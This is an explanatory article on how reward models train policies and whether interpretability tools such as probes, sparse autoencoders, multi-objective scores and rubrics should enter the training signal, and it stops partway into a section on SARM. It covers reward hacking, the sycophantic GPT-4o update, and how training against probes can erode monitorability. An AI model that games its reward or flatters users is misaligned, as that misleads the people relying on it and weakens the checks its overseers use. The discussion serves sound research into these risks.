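# Interpretability in Reward Model Training and the Risk of Optimising Explanations

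## How reward models are trained and where explanations can enter

A reward model is a neural network that gives numerical scores to an AI system's answers. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Developers then use reward models in post-training, the stage that shapes how the model answers people. For some tasks, a program can check the answers by running code or comparing a sum with its solution. No program can check whether a letter of condolence is good, so developers train a reward model to score such answers and then train the chatbot to score highly. The chatbot being trained is called the policy.

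Interpretability is the study of how neural networks work internally and why they produce their outputs. Researchers have mostly applied it to finished models, but some now want to use it during training, as part of the reward. Others think this is a serious mistake, because training would then push the policy to score well on the same tools that people rely on to inspect it. Much of the disagreement depends on the details of how the training works.

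### From preference pairs to a score

Reward models are usually trained on comparisons. A person, or a language model standing in for one, sees a prompt with two replies and picks the better one. Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons are used because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Annotators often rate how strongly they prefer a reply on a five- or eight-point scale, but training commonly uses only which reply they preferred. The chosen reply may be incorrect, since it only has to be better than the other. The data also don't include the reasons for a choice, even if annotators tend to pick the longer reply or the one that agrees with the user.

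The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, connects these choices to scores. If reply A has score $r_A$ and reply B has score $r_B$, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Scores of 2 and 1 therefore imply a probability of $1/(1+e^{-1})$, about 73%, that the annotator prefers the first reply. Scores of 102 and 101 imply the same probability, because it depends only on the difference between the scores.

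Developers build the network, as Lambert describes, by adding a small linear layer to a language model to convert its final internal state into a single number. Training then adjusts the network to lower the loss $-\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$, averaged over all the pairs. If the network scores the chosen reply one point above the rejected reply, the loss on that pair is 0.31; if it scores the chosen reply one point below, the loss is 1.31. Anything in the text that helps to predict the choice helps to lower the loss, so length, tone and flattery can all affect the score alongside accuracy, and the score does not show which of them contributed.

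### From a score to a policy

The next step trains the policy to earn high scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the usual objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the reply, $r$ the reward model's score and $\pi$ the policy. The subtracted term is the KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's output probabilities away from those of a reference model, normally the policy as it stood before this stage. The number $\beta$ sets the price. The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it discourages a collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

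This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Under this formula, a small scoring error can have a large effect. One extra point of reward multiplies a reply's odds relative to another reply by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 2.7 when $\beta$ is 1 and about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1. If the extra point came from flattery, the ideal policy under the weaker penalty, $\beta = 0.1$, would flatter almost every time.

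Training moves towards this solution in small steps, usually with a policy-gradient method. The policy generates replies, the reward model scores them, and each update makes the words of high-scoring replies more probable. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a widely used version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, the policy generates several replies (64 in the original experiments). The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. For example, four replies with rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0 have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.71, so the best reply gets +1.41, the middle two get 0 and the worst gets −1.41. GRPO also caps the size of each update and adds the KL penalty to the loss rather than the rewards.

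If developers add an interpretability score to the reward, the group comparison cancels out the score's effect for any property that all replies share equally. For example, if a policy flatters equally in all 64 replies, a penalty on flattery does not push it to flatter less, however large the penalty is.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the exact solution to the KL-regularised reward objective to express the reward as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives a loss that trains the policy directly on the preference pairs. The reward is implicit in the difference between the policy and its reference model, so developers have no separate scoring network to inspect.

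### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

A reward model's score is a proxy for what developers want, and training optimises for that proxy. Lambert quotes the popular form of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a ...". The economist Charles Goodhart's original version was that statistical regularities tend to break down once somebody uses them for control. In AI training the result is reward hacking, where a policy gains reward without doing what its designers wanted. Lambert's examples include long, confident replies that are no more helpful than short ones, and rare tokens (word fragments) that a policy repeats because of a quirk in the reward model. Reward hacking differs from overfitting, in which a model does badly on new examples of its task. A policy that hacks its reward can keep scoring well on new prompts, because the flaw is in the score itself.

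Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect without collecting huge numbers of human judgements. They used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges, trained a proxy reward model on its labels, and optimised against the proxy. Past a certain point, further optimisation lowered the gold-standard score. In *Lecture 9* of a course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert describes a case with real users. The training run for an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o had looked healthy on the company's metrics, but the updated model, released on 25 April 2025, validated nearly anything people told it. OpenAI withdrew the update on 28 April.

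A KL penalty limits how far a policy can move towards such behaviour, but it does not identify which part of the reward is at fault. Interpretability might help to find that part.

### Features, probes and sparse autoencoders

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. A feature is a pattern in these activations that corresponds to a concept, such as the harmfulness of a request or the truth of a claim. Researchers often treat a feature as a direction, so that activations further along it indicate more of the concept, although some concepts have curved or many-dimensional shapes. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that a model can track a concept internally even when it cannot put it into words accurately. Because a feature may accompany a behaviour without contributing to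 it, researchers raise or lower the feature and check whether the output changes.

A probe is a small classifier that detects a concept from a model's activations. To make one, researchers gather texts with and without the concept, run them through the model, record the activations at some layer and fit the classifier to tell the two sets apart. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, called probes a "really boring technique" that works. They also take little compute to run, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that Google has added them to production deployments of its Gemini models. A probe detects only the concept its makers had in mind, and errors in their labels carry over to it.

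A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers do not need to choose a concept in advance. The encoder turns the activations into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, and the decoder multiplies each remaining entry by a stored direction and adds up the results to approximate the original activations. People or language models then label the entries by looking at the texts that activate them. *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay by the interpretability company Goodfire, illustrates the use of such a dictionary with a training text in which a model does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. The dictionary split the training update from this text into labelled parts, including mathematics and pirate speech, but also "encouraging and positive language", which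 had little to do with the lesson. Sparse autoencoders may not be necessary for this work. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the ordinary neurons in a model's MLP layers give an equally sparse set of features.

### Explaining a score and explaining conduct

An "explanation" can mean an account of why the reward model gave a reply its score or of why the policy wrote the reply. The two are easy to confuse, and evidence for one often doesn't support the other.

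When a policy assures a user that a hopeless business plan is brilliant, inspecting the reward model might show that the reply scored higher because it agreed with the user. The reward model's activations cannot show whether the policy wrote the reply because it misjudged the plan or because earlier training had made praise its default.

Explaining even the score alone takes more than finding the relevant feature. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) distinguish the concepts a model expresses from the concepts it relies on. A reader can see that a résumé mentions gender, but must examine the screening model's computation to learn whether its score depends on gender. Likewise, a reward model may detect that a reply agrees with the user without scoring the reply higher for that reason.

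Prasad and colleagues' set-up shows how the two kinds of explanation can be confused. They reward a policy for retracting or correcting its own false claims, and a probe supplies the central part of the reward. During training, the probe reads the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as that copy processes the policy's text. Its readings therefore reflect how the copy represents the text and do not directly record what the policy was computing when it wrote.

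### Where interpretability can enter

In diagnostic use, researchers inspect a finished reward model or policy and report what they find to people. In productive use, their findings help determine the reward used in training. An error in a diagnostic explanation misleads a reader, who may catch it, but in productive use the same error becomes part of what the policy is rewarded for. One instrument can serve both purposes. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes probes that monitor a model for help with cyberattacks, and proposes to study whether their scores could also guide training. It leaves open how well the probes would work against a model that tries to evade them, particularly one trained on their scores.

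Reward models and probes are not sharply distinct. A commenter on Nanda (2026), *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, observed that a reward model with a linear last layer is basically a probe, and that developers have trained against those for years. This is right in form, but training a probe normally leaves the underlying model unchanged, while reward-model training usually adjusts the whole network. The reward model also learns to predict whatever annotators chose, a concept that nobody has spelled out.

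Interpretability can help to produce the training signal at four points.

1. The preference labels. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, use a sparse autoencoder to find concepts that separate chosen from rejected replies before training starts. Developers can then remove or down-weight examples in which an unwanted concept explains the choice. A detector (any probe or language-model judge that flags unwanted behaviour) can also influence which reply gets the label "chosen". All this works with DPO too, since DPO trains on the pairs.

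2. The reward model's architecture. Developers can design the model to give separate scores for, say, correctness and brevity, and then add them up with weights. Bhalla and colleagues show that an ordinary single score already amounts to a sum of such terms, provided that the qualities are statistically independent. Length and thoroughness plainly are not.

3. The reward value. Developers can leave the reward model alone and correct its output, with $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda s(x,y)$, where $s$ is a detector's score for an unwanted concept and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. With the sign reversed, the formula rewards a concept that they want.

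4. A loss term that sends gradients through a probe. Gradients are the signals that determine how training changes each weight. Here developers add a probe's reading of the policy's own activations to the loss, and let the gradients flow back through the probe into the policy.

The last two can use the same probe but differ greatly, as Fel and colleagues explain. When the probe's score serves only as a reward, each update changes which replies the policy tends to write. When gradients pass through the probe, the update also changes the score that a given reply receives, so the penalty can shrink while the text stays the same. Scores can still change with the gradients blocked if the probe reads the policy's own activations, because these shift as the policy's weights change. Running the probe on a frozen copy of the policy prevents this.

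Researchers also steer a policy's activations during training, or prompt the policy to show an unwanted trait so that it need not learn the trait as a general habit. These methods change what the policy learns from a reward without changing the reward.

Opinion on using interpretability in training falls into four broad positions. One is to build rewards from named and weighted qualities, so that people can see what training rewards and correct it. Another, which Prasad and colleagues advance, is to draw rewards from a model's internal features, as a cheap substitute for outside graders on tasks that no program can check. A third is to keep interpretability out of training. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 argument for this position: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."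 The fourth is to allow it under conditions, which for Nanda depend on the technique, the behaviour it targets and what experiments show about the damage to other tools.

Even those who favour conditions disagree about which ones to set. Nanda worries more about probes that developers keep retraining during training than about frozen ones. However, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that continuously updated probes improved behaviour, whereas frozen probes let harmful compliance persist.

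## The case for building rewards from named, weighted qualities

An ordinary reward model gives each reply a single number, so a fluent reply with a factual error can score the same as an accurate reply that leaves out half the answer. Supporters of named, weighted scores want developers to see such differences so they can find and remove a bad preference before using the reward to train a model.

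*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) explains the idea with a reward model that favours long replies. Suppose 40% of a score comes from helpfulness and 60% from length. A developer who sees those figures can predict that the policy will learn to pad its answers, and can change the split to 100% helpfulness. For example, reply A might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for length, and reply B 0.5 and 0.8. Under the original weights, A gets 0.54 and B gets 0.68, so training would push the policy towards B. With no weight on length, A wins by 0.9 to 0.5. The developer of an ordinary reward model would have to notice that replies were getting longer, guess why, and collect new preference data.

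In a post about their model, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) call such a reward "debuggable". They also hope that human checking could make reward models "deeply and comprehensively consistent with human values". This goes much further than the length example supports. It requires a complete list of the qualities that matter, and scores that measure the qualities they are named after.

They also argue that training directly on ratings preserves the size of the gap between two replies' ratings. Some datasets contain ratings on a scale, which developers convert into preference pairs. A pair of replies rated 5 and 1 then becomes the same kind of training example as a pair rated 3 and 2.

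### ArmoRM, step by step

Wang, Xiong and colleagues built ArmoRM (absolute-rating multi-objective reward model) in 2024. It is old for this field, but researchers still compare new designs with it.

The team started with ratings on 19 named objectives, gathered from eight datasets. One dataset supplied helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Others supplied truthfulness, honesty, safety and several qualities of computer code. Some objectives overlapped, such as two versions of helpfulness, but the team kept them separate because human annotators had rated one and GPT-4 the other, under different instructions. The team rescaled all the ratings to between 0 and 1. No reply had all 19 ratings, so training skipped the missing ones.

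Next came a scoring head for each objective. The team started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which several of its members had helped to train as an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model in earlier work, and froze it. They ran each prompt and reply through this backbone, recorded the activations $f(x,y)$ at the last token, and fitted a linear layer $w$ to predict the ratings $r$:

$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert w^\top f(x,y) - r \rVert^2$$

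Each head is therefore a linear probe on an already trained reward model. The backbone did not change, so fitting the heads needed only an ordinary processor.

The team then had to combine the 19 scores into one. They considered fixed weights too rigid, because safety matters a great deal for a prompt that could lead to a dangerous answer and hardly at all for an algebra question. They added a gating network, a small neural network that takes the backbone's activations for the prompt as input and outputs 19 non-negative weights that sum to 1. They trained it on ten datasets of preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, keeping the backbone and heads frozen. Because the gating network's input doesn't include the reply, two replies to the same prompt always get the same weights.

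The last step dealt with length. Most of the 19 scores rose with verbosity, and weights that cannot be negative cannot cancel that out. The team therefore subtracted some of the verbosity score from each of the others:

$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}$$

They chose each $\lambda_i$ so that the corrected score had zero rank correlation with verbosity across a reference dataset. With $g_i(x)$ as the gating weights, the final reward is

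$$R = \sum_i g_i(x)\, r_i' = \sum_i g_i(x)\, r_i \;-\; \Big(\sum_i g_i(x)\,\lambda_i\Big)\, r_{\text{verbose}}$$

The second form shows that the correction is effectively a penalty on verbosity whose size varies with the prompt. The correlation is zero on average over the reference data, but it may not be zero for a particular kind of prompt, or for the replies of a policy that has trained against the score for a while.

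The post includes a demonstration with the prompt "What are some synonyms for the word 'beautiful'?" After the correction, the weights furthest from zero were 0.199 on code complexity, −0.109 on verbosity and 0.079 on following instructions. The correction should produce a negative weight on verbosity, but the weight on code complexity looks like a mistake, since the prompt has nothing to do with code. It may be harmless if the code-complexity score hardly varies between lists of synonyms. The weight alone isn't enough to tell, because a quality's nominal weight can differ from its effective influence on the ranking. An advocate of these models could fairly reply that an ordinary reward model would not have revealed the oddity at all.

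ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, then the standard test, which mostly measures how often a reward model gives the better of two replies the higher score. The ordinary reward model that served as its backbone scored 83.6. Most of the gain came from reasoning (86.4 to 97.3) and harder chat questions (65.1 to 76.8), while the score on easy chat questions fell from 99.4 to 96.9. A reward model with 340 billion parameters scored only 0.3 points more than ArmoRM. But ArmoRM had also learned from additional ratings and preference pairs, and the comparison did not include a single-score model with the same additional training, so some of the 5.4-point gain over the backbone may have come from the data alone.

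### Accuracy on current benchmarks

ArmoRM led the RewardBench leaderboard in May 2024. By September 2025 it was 24th, according to *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026). By then the benchmark was also no longer useful for comparing the best models. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) points out that the top scores left little room for improvement, and that GPT-4 had decided some of the right answers, which helped reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences.

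*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of the RewardBench test for reward models. On most questions, a model must pick the one correct reply out of four, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. The questions cover factual errors, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic, and a separate category tests whether a model treats equally good answers alike. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original.

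*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) reports 66.5 for ArmoRM on this benchmark and 84.1 for the team's own best model trained on the standard version of their data. Both models have 8 billion parameters, but the Skywork model is an ordinary Bradley-Terry model with a single score. Data probably explains much of the gap. The team trained on 26 million curated preference pairs, and found with an early version of the data that about 290,000 pairs were enough to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

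*Multi-Head ProbeRM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) describes the newest model in ArmoRM's line, which uses five linear probes trained on a frozen reward model to score accuracy, compliance with instructions, clarity, coverage, and fidelity to context and tone. Two language models supplied the training grades, from 1 to 5, for the replies in 10,000 preference pairs. ProbeRM has no gating network. Its reward is the plain average of the five scores, so anyone can see that each has a weight of one fifth.

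The table compares these models on RewardBench 2 and two other tests. JudgeBench pairs right and wrong answers to difficult questions, and RM-Bench tests whether a reward model detects small differences in content when length and formatting vary.

| Reward model | Tested by | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, 19 scores | Liu and colleagues | 66.5 | 59.7 | 69.2 |
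| ArmoRM, 19 scores | Wang, Wu and colleagues | 65.4 | 53.4 | 67.6 |
| ProbeRM on Qwen3-8B, five scores | Wang, Wu and colleagues | 69.5 | 65.3 | 73.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 on Qwen3-8B, one score | Liu and colleagues | 78.2 | 73.4 | 82.6 |

ProbeRM beats ArmoRM, but a single-score model built on the same base language model beats ProbeRM by 8 to 10 points. Wang, Wu and colleagues left that model out of their comparison. The training data again differ enormously, and ProbeRM's backbone was trained on about 95,000 preference pairs.

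Wang, Wu and colleagues ran a fairer test of whether readability reduces accuracy by holding the data fixed. They replaced the five probes with one, trained to predict the average of the same five grades. Over four benchmarks, the five-probe version averaged 68.1% and the single probe 67.0%. With a smaller, 4-billion-parameter backbone, the figures were 66.0% and 65.9%. Splitting the score into named parts did not reduce accuracy in this test and may have raised it slightly. The low position of these models on current benchmarks is therefore weak evidence against named scores, and better evidence that nobody has yet trained such a model on the best data.

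The named qualities overlap, however. The same team took 200 good replies and made five versions of each, every version worse in one named quality. On average, the score for the damaged quality always fell the most. But when they damaged clarity, the clarity score fell by 0.93 and the compliance score by 0.86, so a developer who saw only the scores could easily have misdiagnosed the problem.

### Concept bottlenecks and the price of labels

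A concept bottleneck is a model that first predicts a set of human-readable concepts and then makes its final prediction from those concepts alone. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, applied this design to reward models and called the result CB-RM. Its reward is

$$r(x,y) = \sum_k w_k(x)\, c_k(x,y)$$

where $c_k$ is the reply's score on concept $k$ and $w_k$ is a weight that a second network sets from the prompt. This looks like ArmoRM's formula, but the training differs. CB-RM learns its concepts and its preferences together, and the same ten concepts apply to every example: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. ArmoRM's patchwork of datasets gave it duplicate concepts and uneven coverage, which Laguna and colleagues wanted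 to avoid.

In principle, a reply can affect the reward only through its concept scores. However, a score can carry information unrelated to the concept it is named after, a problem known as concept leakage.

The bottleneck needs labels for its concepts as well as for overall preference. In CB-RM, a concept label records which of two replies does better on that concept, so ten concepts require ten extra labels per pair, or 400,000 for 40,000 pairs. Laguna and colleagues therefore collect only some of them, in batches of 320, and retrain the model after each batch.

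To choose the labels, they use expected information gain, which estimates how much a label would teach the model. Let $p$ be the predicted probability that the first reply does better on a concept. Different plausible versions of the model give different values of $p$. The gain is

$$\text{EIG} = H\big[\mathbb{E}(p)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[H(p)\big]$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit for a coin toss and 0 for a sure thing. (The paper prints the two terms the other way round, which would make every gain zero or negative.)

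Suppose one version of the model gives a 90% chance that the first reply is more honest, and another gives 10%. Their average is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit, but each version's own prediction has an entropy of only 0.47 bits. The gain is the difference, 0.53 bits, and the label is worth collecting because it would show which version is wrong. If both versions instead give 50%, the average is the same but the gain is zero. The two replies may be equally honest, in which case the model would learn nothing from a label.

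Laguna and colleagues tested this on UltraFeedback, a collection of about 64,000 prompts with four replies each. Across five random seeds, choosing labels by expected information gain raised concept accuracy faster than choosing them at random. Choosing the concepts with the widest spread of predicted scores made little difference, which fits the example above, where uncertainty alone is a poor guide to how useful a label will be. Accuracy on overall preference stayed about the same with every method. They report the results as learning curves and don't state how many labels were saved, so the study shows that choosing labels carefully helps, but not how much it would reduce labelling costs.

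The comparison also does not show how much the bottleneck reduces accuracy, because every method used it and there was no ordinary reward model to measure them against. More seriously, GPT-4o supplied the concept labels, and the team computed each "preferred" reply from a weighted sum of those same labels to keep the reward interpretable. The ten concepts were therefore bound to be enough to explain the preferences, so the comparison does not test whether they can account for what people actually prefer, which a critic of this approach would doubt.

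The savings also depended on the underlying language model. When the team switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3, extra concept labels brought little or no improvement. They suspect that Llama 3's training data included UltraFeedback.

### Adding measured qualities to an ordinary score

Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, take a less strict approach. They keep the ordinary text-based score and add four measured quantities to it: the reply's length, its toxicity, whether it is a refusal, and how similar its meaning is to the prompt's. The reward is

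$$r = w^\top h + \phi^\top f + \psi^\top (h \odot f)$$

Here $h$ is the language model's representation of the text and $f$ is the list of four measurements. The first term is the usual score, the second gives each measurement its own weight, and the third lets a measurement's effect depend on the text, so a refusal can raise a reply's score when the request is dangerous and lower it when the request is harmless.

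Ten models were trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, about 161,000 pairs of replies that people had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness, and all ten improved. The best, a DeBERTa model with roughly 435 million parameters, went from ranking 72% of pairs correctly to 83%. Its ROC-AUC, which measures how well scores separate two classes (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), rose from 0.74 to 0.84. When measurements were added one at a time, toxicity helped most (78% of pairs correct), followed by similarity (77%), length (75%) and refusal (74%).

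These gains are surprisingly large for four numbers, most of which a language model should be able to work out from the text. The gain from length is especially odd, because chosen replies in this dataset average 956 characters and rejected ones 940. Repeating the results on other data would be useful.

This hybrid also uses length for a different purpose from ArmoRM, which measures verbosity in order to subtract it. Oprea and Bâra include length because it helps predict which reply annotators chose, and a reward model that copies annotators' bias towards longer replies will score better on a test made of their choices. Developers can read the weight on length and set it to zero before training a policy. But $h$ can also represent length, so this may leave some of the bias in place.

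### Rubrics

The designs above all train a model to produce the named scores. A rubric instead lists what a good reply to a particular prompt would contain, and a judge, usually a general-purpose language model, checks the reply against each criterion. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) write in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that rubrics appeal because they provide "more interpretable and controllable supervision" than a judge's overall rating. For example, a doctor who knows nothing about machine learning can read a medical rubric and object to one of its criteria.

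Each criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, positive for something the reply should do and negative for something it should avoid. The judge returns $g_k = 1$ if the criterion holds for the reply and $g_k = 0$ if it does not. Mahmoud and colleagues compute the reward as

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

A reply's reward is the sum of the weights of the good qualities it shows and the bad ones it avoids, divided by the total weight of all the qualities to keep the reward between 0 and 1.

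Take a user who has burned a hand on a pan. The rubric might have three criteria:

- advises cooling the burn under running water (+5)
- explains when to see a doctor (+3)
- recommends putting butter on the burn (−4)

Ignoring signs, the weights add up to 12. A reply that recommends cool water and mentions neither doctors nor butter earns 5 for the water, 0 for the doctor and 4 for avoiding butter. Its reward is 9/12, or 0.75.

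Another common formula, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) treats as standard, subtracts the penalties, divides by the positive weights alone and cuts off anything outside the range from 0 to 1. The same reply then gets 5/8, or about 0.63. Here are four possible replies under both formulas:

| Reply | First formula | Second formula |
|---|---|---|
| Cool water only | 9/12 = 0.75 | 5/8 = 0.63 |
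| Cool water, when to see a doctor, and butter | 8/12 = 0.67 | 4/8 = 0.50 |
| Sympathy and no advice | 4/12 = 0.33 | 0/8 = 0 |
| Butter only | 0/12 = 0 | −4/8, cut off at 0 |

The first formula gives a third of the marks to a reply with no advice, but under GRPO this makes no difference as long as no score hits the cut-off. GRPO standardises the rewards within each group, and for a given prompt the two formulas then differ only by a shift and a rescaling. The cut-off matters because the second formula gives both "butter only" and "no advice" 0, so a policy that recommends butter gains nothing by merely leaving it out.

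The second reply scores fairly well in both columns despite its bad advice, because it meets the other two criteria. Developers who disagree with this result can raise the penalty, and supporters favour rubrics because they allow this kind of correction. Being able to correct the scores doesn't establish that a policy that learns to satisfy the criteria also gives better answers.

A judge can also read all of a rubric's criteria and their importance at once and return a single overall score, which *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) calls implicit aggregation. This saves computation, but the weighing happens inside the judge, where nobody can inspect it.

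### What each design leaves hidden

All of these designs have a readable layer on top of a neural network that remains opaque.

| Design | What people can read | What stays hidden | Extra labelling or judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 19 scores, and their weights for each prompt | How the backbone produces the scores; why the gating network picks those weights | Ratings from eight datasets |
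| ProbeRM | Five scores with equal weights | How the backbone produces the scores | Grades from two language models on 20,000 replies |
| CB-RM | Ten concept scores, and their weights for each prompt | How the networks produce the scores and the weights | Concept labels, bought selectively |
| Feature hybrid | Four measurements and their direct weights | The text score, and how it interacts with the measurements | None by hand, since software computes the measurements |
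| Rubric with a judge | Criteria, weights and each verdict | Why the judge reached a verdict | A rubric for each prompt, and judging throughout training |

The backbone is the largest hidden part in the first three. A correctness score of 0.8 shows how much correctness adds to the reward, but not whether the network checked facts or responded to a confident tone. Finding out takes the same internal tools that an ordinary reward model would need. *reward-lens* (2026) applied such tools to ArmoRM and to an earlier single-score Skywork model, and measured how far through each model's layers half of the final difference between two replies had appeared. In the Skywork model this happened about 90% of the way through, whatever quality separated the replies. In ArmoRM, whose output is readable, it happened earlier on average and varied much more from pair to pair.

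A gating network also makes the weights harder to review, because it sets new ones for every prompt and developers can check only a sample. With fixed weights, they can agree once that safety should count for a fifth of the reward. ProbeRM uses fixed weights, but as a result it counts tone as heavily as accuracy in a question about drug doses. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) finds that even equally weighted criteria can contribute unequally to the reward.

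Two developers could publish the same rubric with the same weights and train on quite different rewards, because much depends on the model that judges whether a reply meets each criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several judges with the majority vote of three stronger models on replies to 1,000 medical prompts. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the majority on 92% of criteria and GPT-4o-mini on 83%. Qwen3-30B-A3B agreed on only 62%, and nearly all its errors favoured the policy, with 37% of its verdicts crediting a criterion that the majority rejected.

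Some researchers want to make the labels readable as well. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) describes a system that records how a set of formal rules produced each preference label used in training. An auditor could then trace a bad label to a rule instead of guessing at an annotator's reasons.

Most of the computation for rubrics happens during training, because the judge must read every reply the policy writes. In *MatrixReward* (2026), which compares replies in pairs, judging each criterion separately took 112 judge calls per group of replies and 2 billion tokens in total. Returning all the verdicts for a pair in one call reduced this to 28 calls per group and 0.52 billion tokens in total, and the trained policy's average score fell only from 63.0 to 62.2. The cost can fall by a smaller proportion than the number of calls. In *Decision Models vs.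 LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), one judge cost $1.84 when it took the criteria one at a time and $1.01 when it took the whole rubric at once.

Developers can also judge replies on fewer criteria. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) use a method from educational testing to estimate how difficult each criterion is and how well it separates good replies from bad. When they judged replies on only the most informative half of the criteria, their result was within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO training that used all of them.

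ProbeRM doesn't need a judge during scoring, because its probes are trained on rubric grades in advance. The 8-billion-parameter version scored four benchmarks in 33 minutes, while a judge of the same size with a written rubric took about eleven and a half hours. But ProbeRM applies the same criteria to every prompt. Its 25 criteria came from a sample of 70 preference pairs about general topics, and a developer who wanted to add one about drug interactions, for example, would have to grade the replies again and retrain the probes.

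## The case for drawing rewards from internal features and attributions

Training a model to score a particular quality requires graded examples, and some qualities take a lot of work to grade. Anyone can see whether a reply is brief, but checking its accuracy may mean looking up a date of birth or a court ruling, and a policy in training generates thousands of such claims at every step. Supporters of internal rewards argue that language models often represent properties such as accuracy in their activations even when their written answers don't show it. A probe that reads those activations could then grade replies with very little work.

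### What a model represents but does not write

The most direct evidence comes from Prasad and colleagues. They took false claims that Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, had made in long factual answers, and had Gemma write 256 attempts to correct or withdraw each one. They then picked one attempt per claim in two ways. In one, Gemma rated its own attempts in writing, from 1 to 10. In the other, probes scored the same attempts from Gemma's activations. A single attempt, with no picking, dealt properly with about 17% of the claims. Gemma's written ratings raised this to 22%, and the probes raised it to 34%. (The paper's text gives the gap as nearly 15 points, but its detailed results work out at about 13.)

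The comparison favours the probes, because they were trained on more than 600,000 graded attempts while Gemma had only a written instruction. Some of the gap may therefore come from the extra training rather than from anything Gemma was unable to put into words. Training Gemma as a judge on the same grades would have settled this. Still, a probe cannot look anything up, so most of the information it used was probably already in the activations.

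*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that a model's hidden states predict the factuality of its long answers well. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) trained a lightweight probe on a policy's own activations to predict the policy's average reward from an automatic checker on a given prompt. The probe was often more accurate than a critic, the separate network that usually makes this prediction. However, its predictions served only as a baseline for comparing replies and did not determine which replies were good.

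In a post about their work, Prasad and colleagues suggest three reasons a model might write a false claim even when its activations mark the claim as doubtful. The model may not be treating the task as factual recall, since people also ask it for fiction. Earlier training may have rewarded fluent, confident answers because nobody could easily check them. Or the mechanism that checks a fact may have little connection to the one that writes the sentence. They have not tested these explanations against each other.

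Another argument is that a model can produce the same text through different reasoning processes. For example, it can work out the answer to a sum or guess it correctly. A reward based on the text must score both equally, a problem that *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* (2026) calls "textual reward aliasing". The paper proposes a reward model that scores reasoning from the policy's attention patterns. It has about 46 million parameters, which is small by current standards, and training combines its score with the ordinary reward for a right answer.

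### SARM: a score made of sparse features

A reward model can also compute its own score from internal features. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built such a model, SARM, in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*. They wanted a score with readable parts, like ArmoRM's, without the costly ratings ArmoRM needs, and they objected that a score for "helpfulness" is itself opaque.

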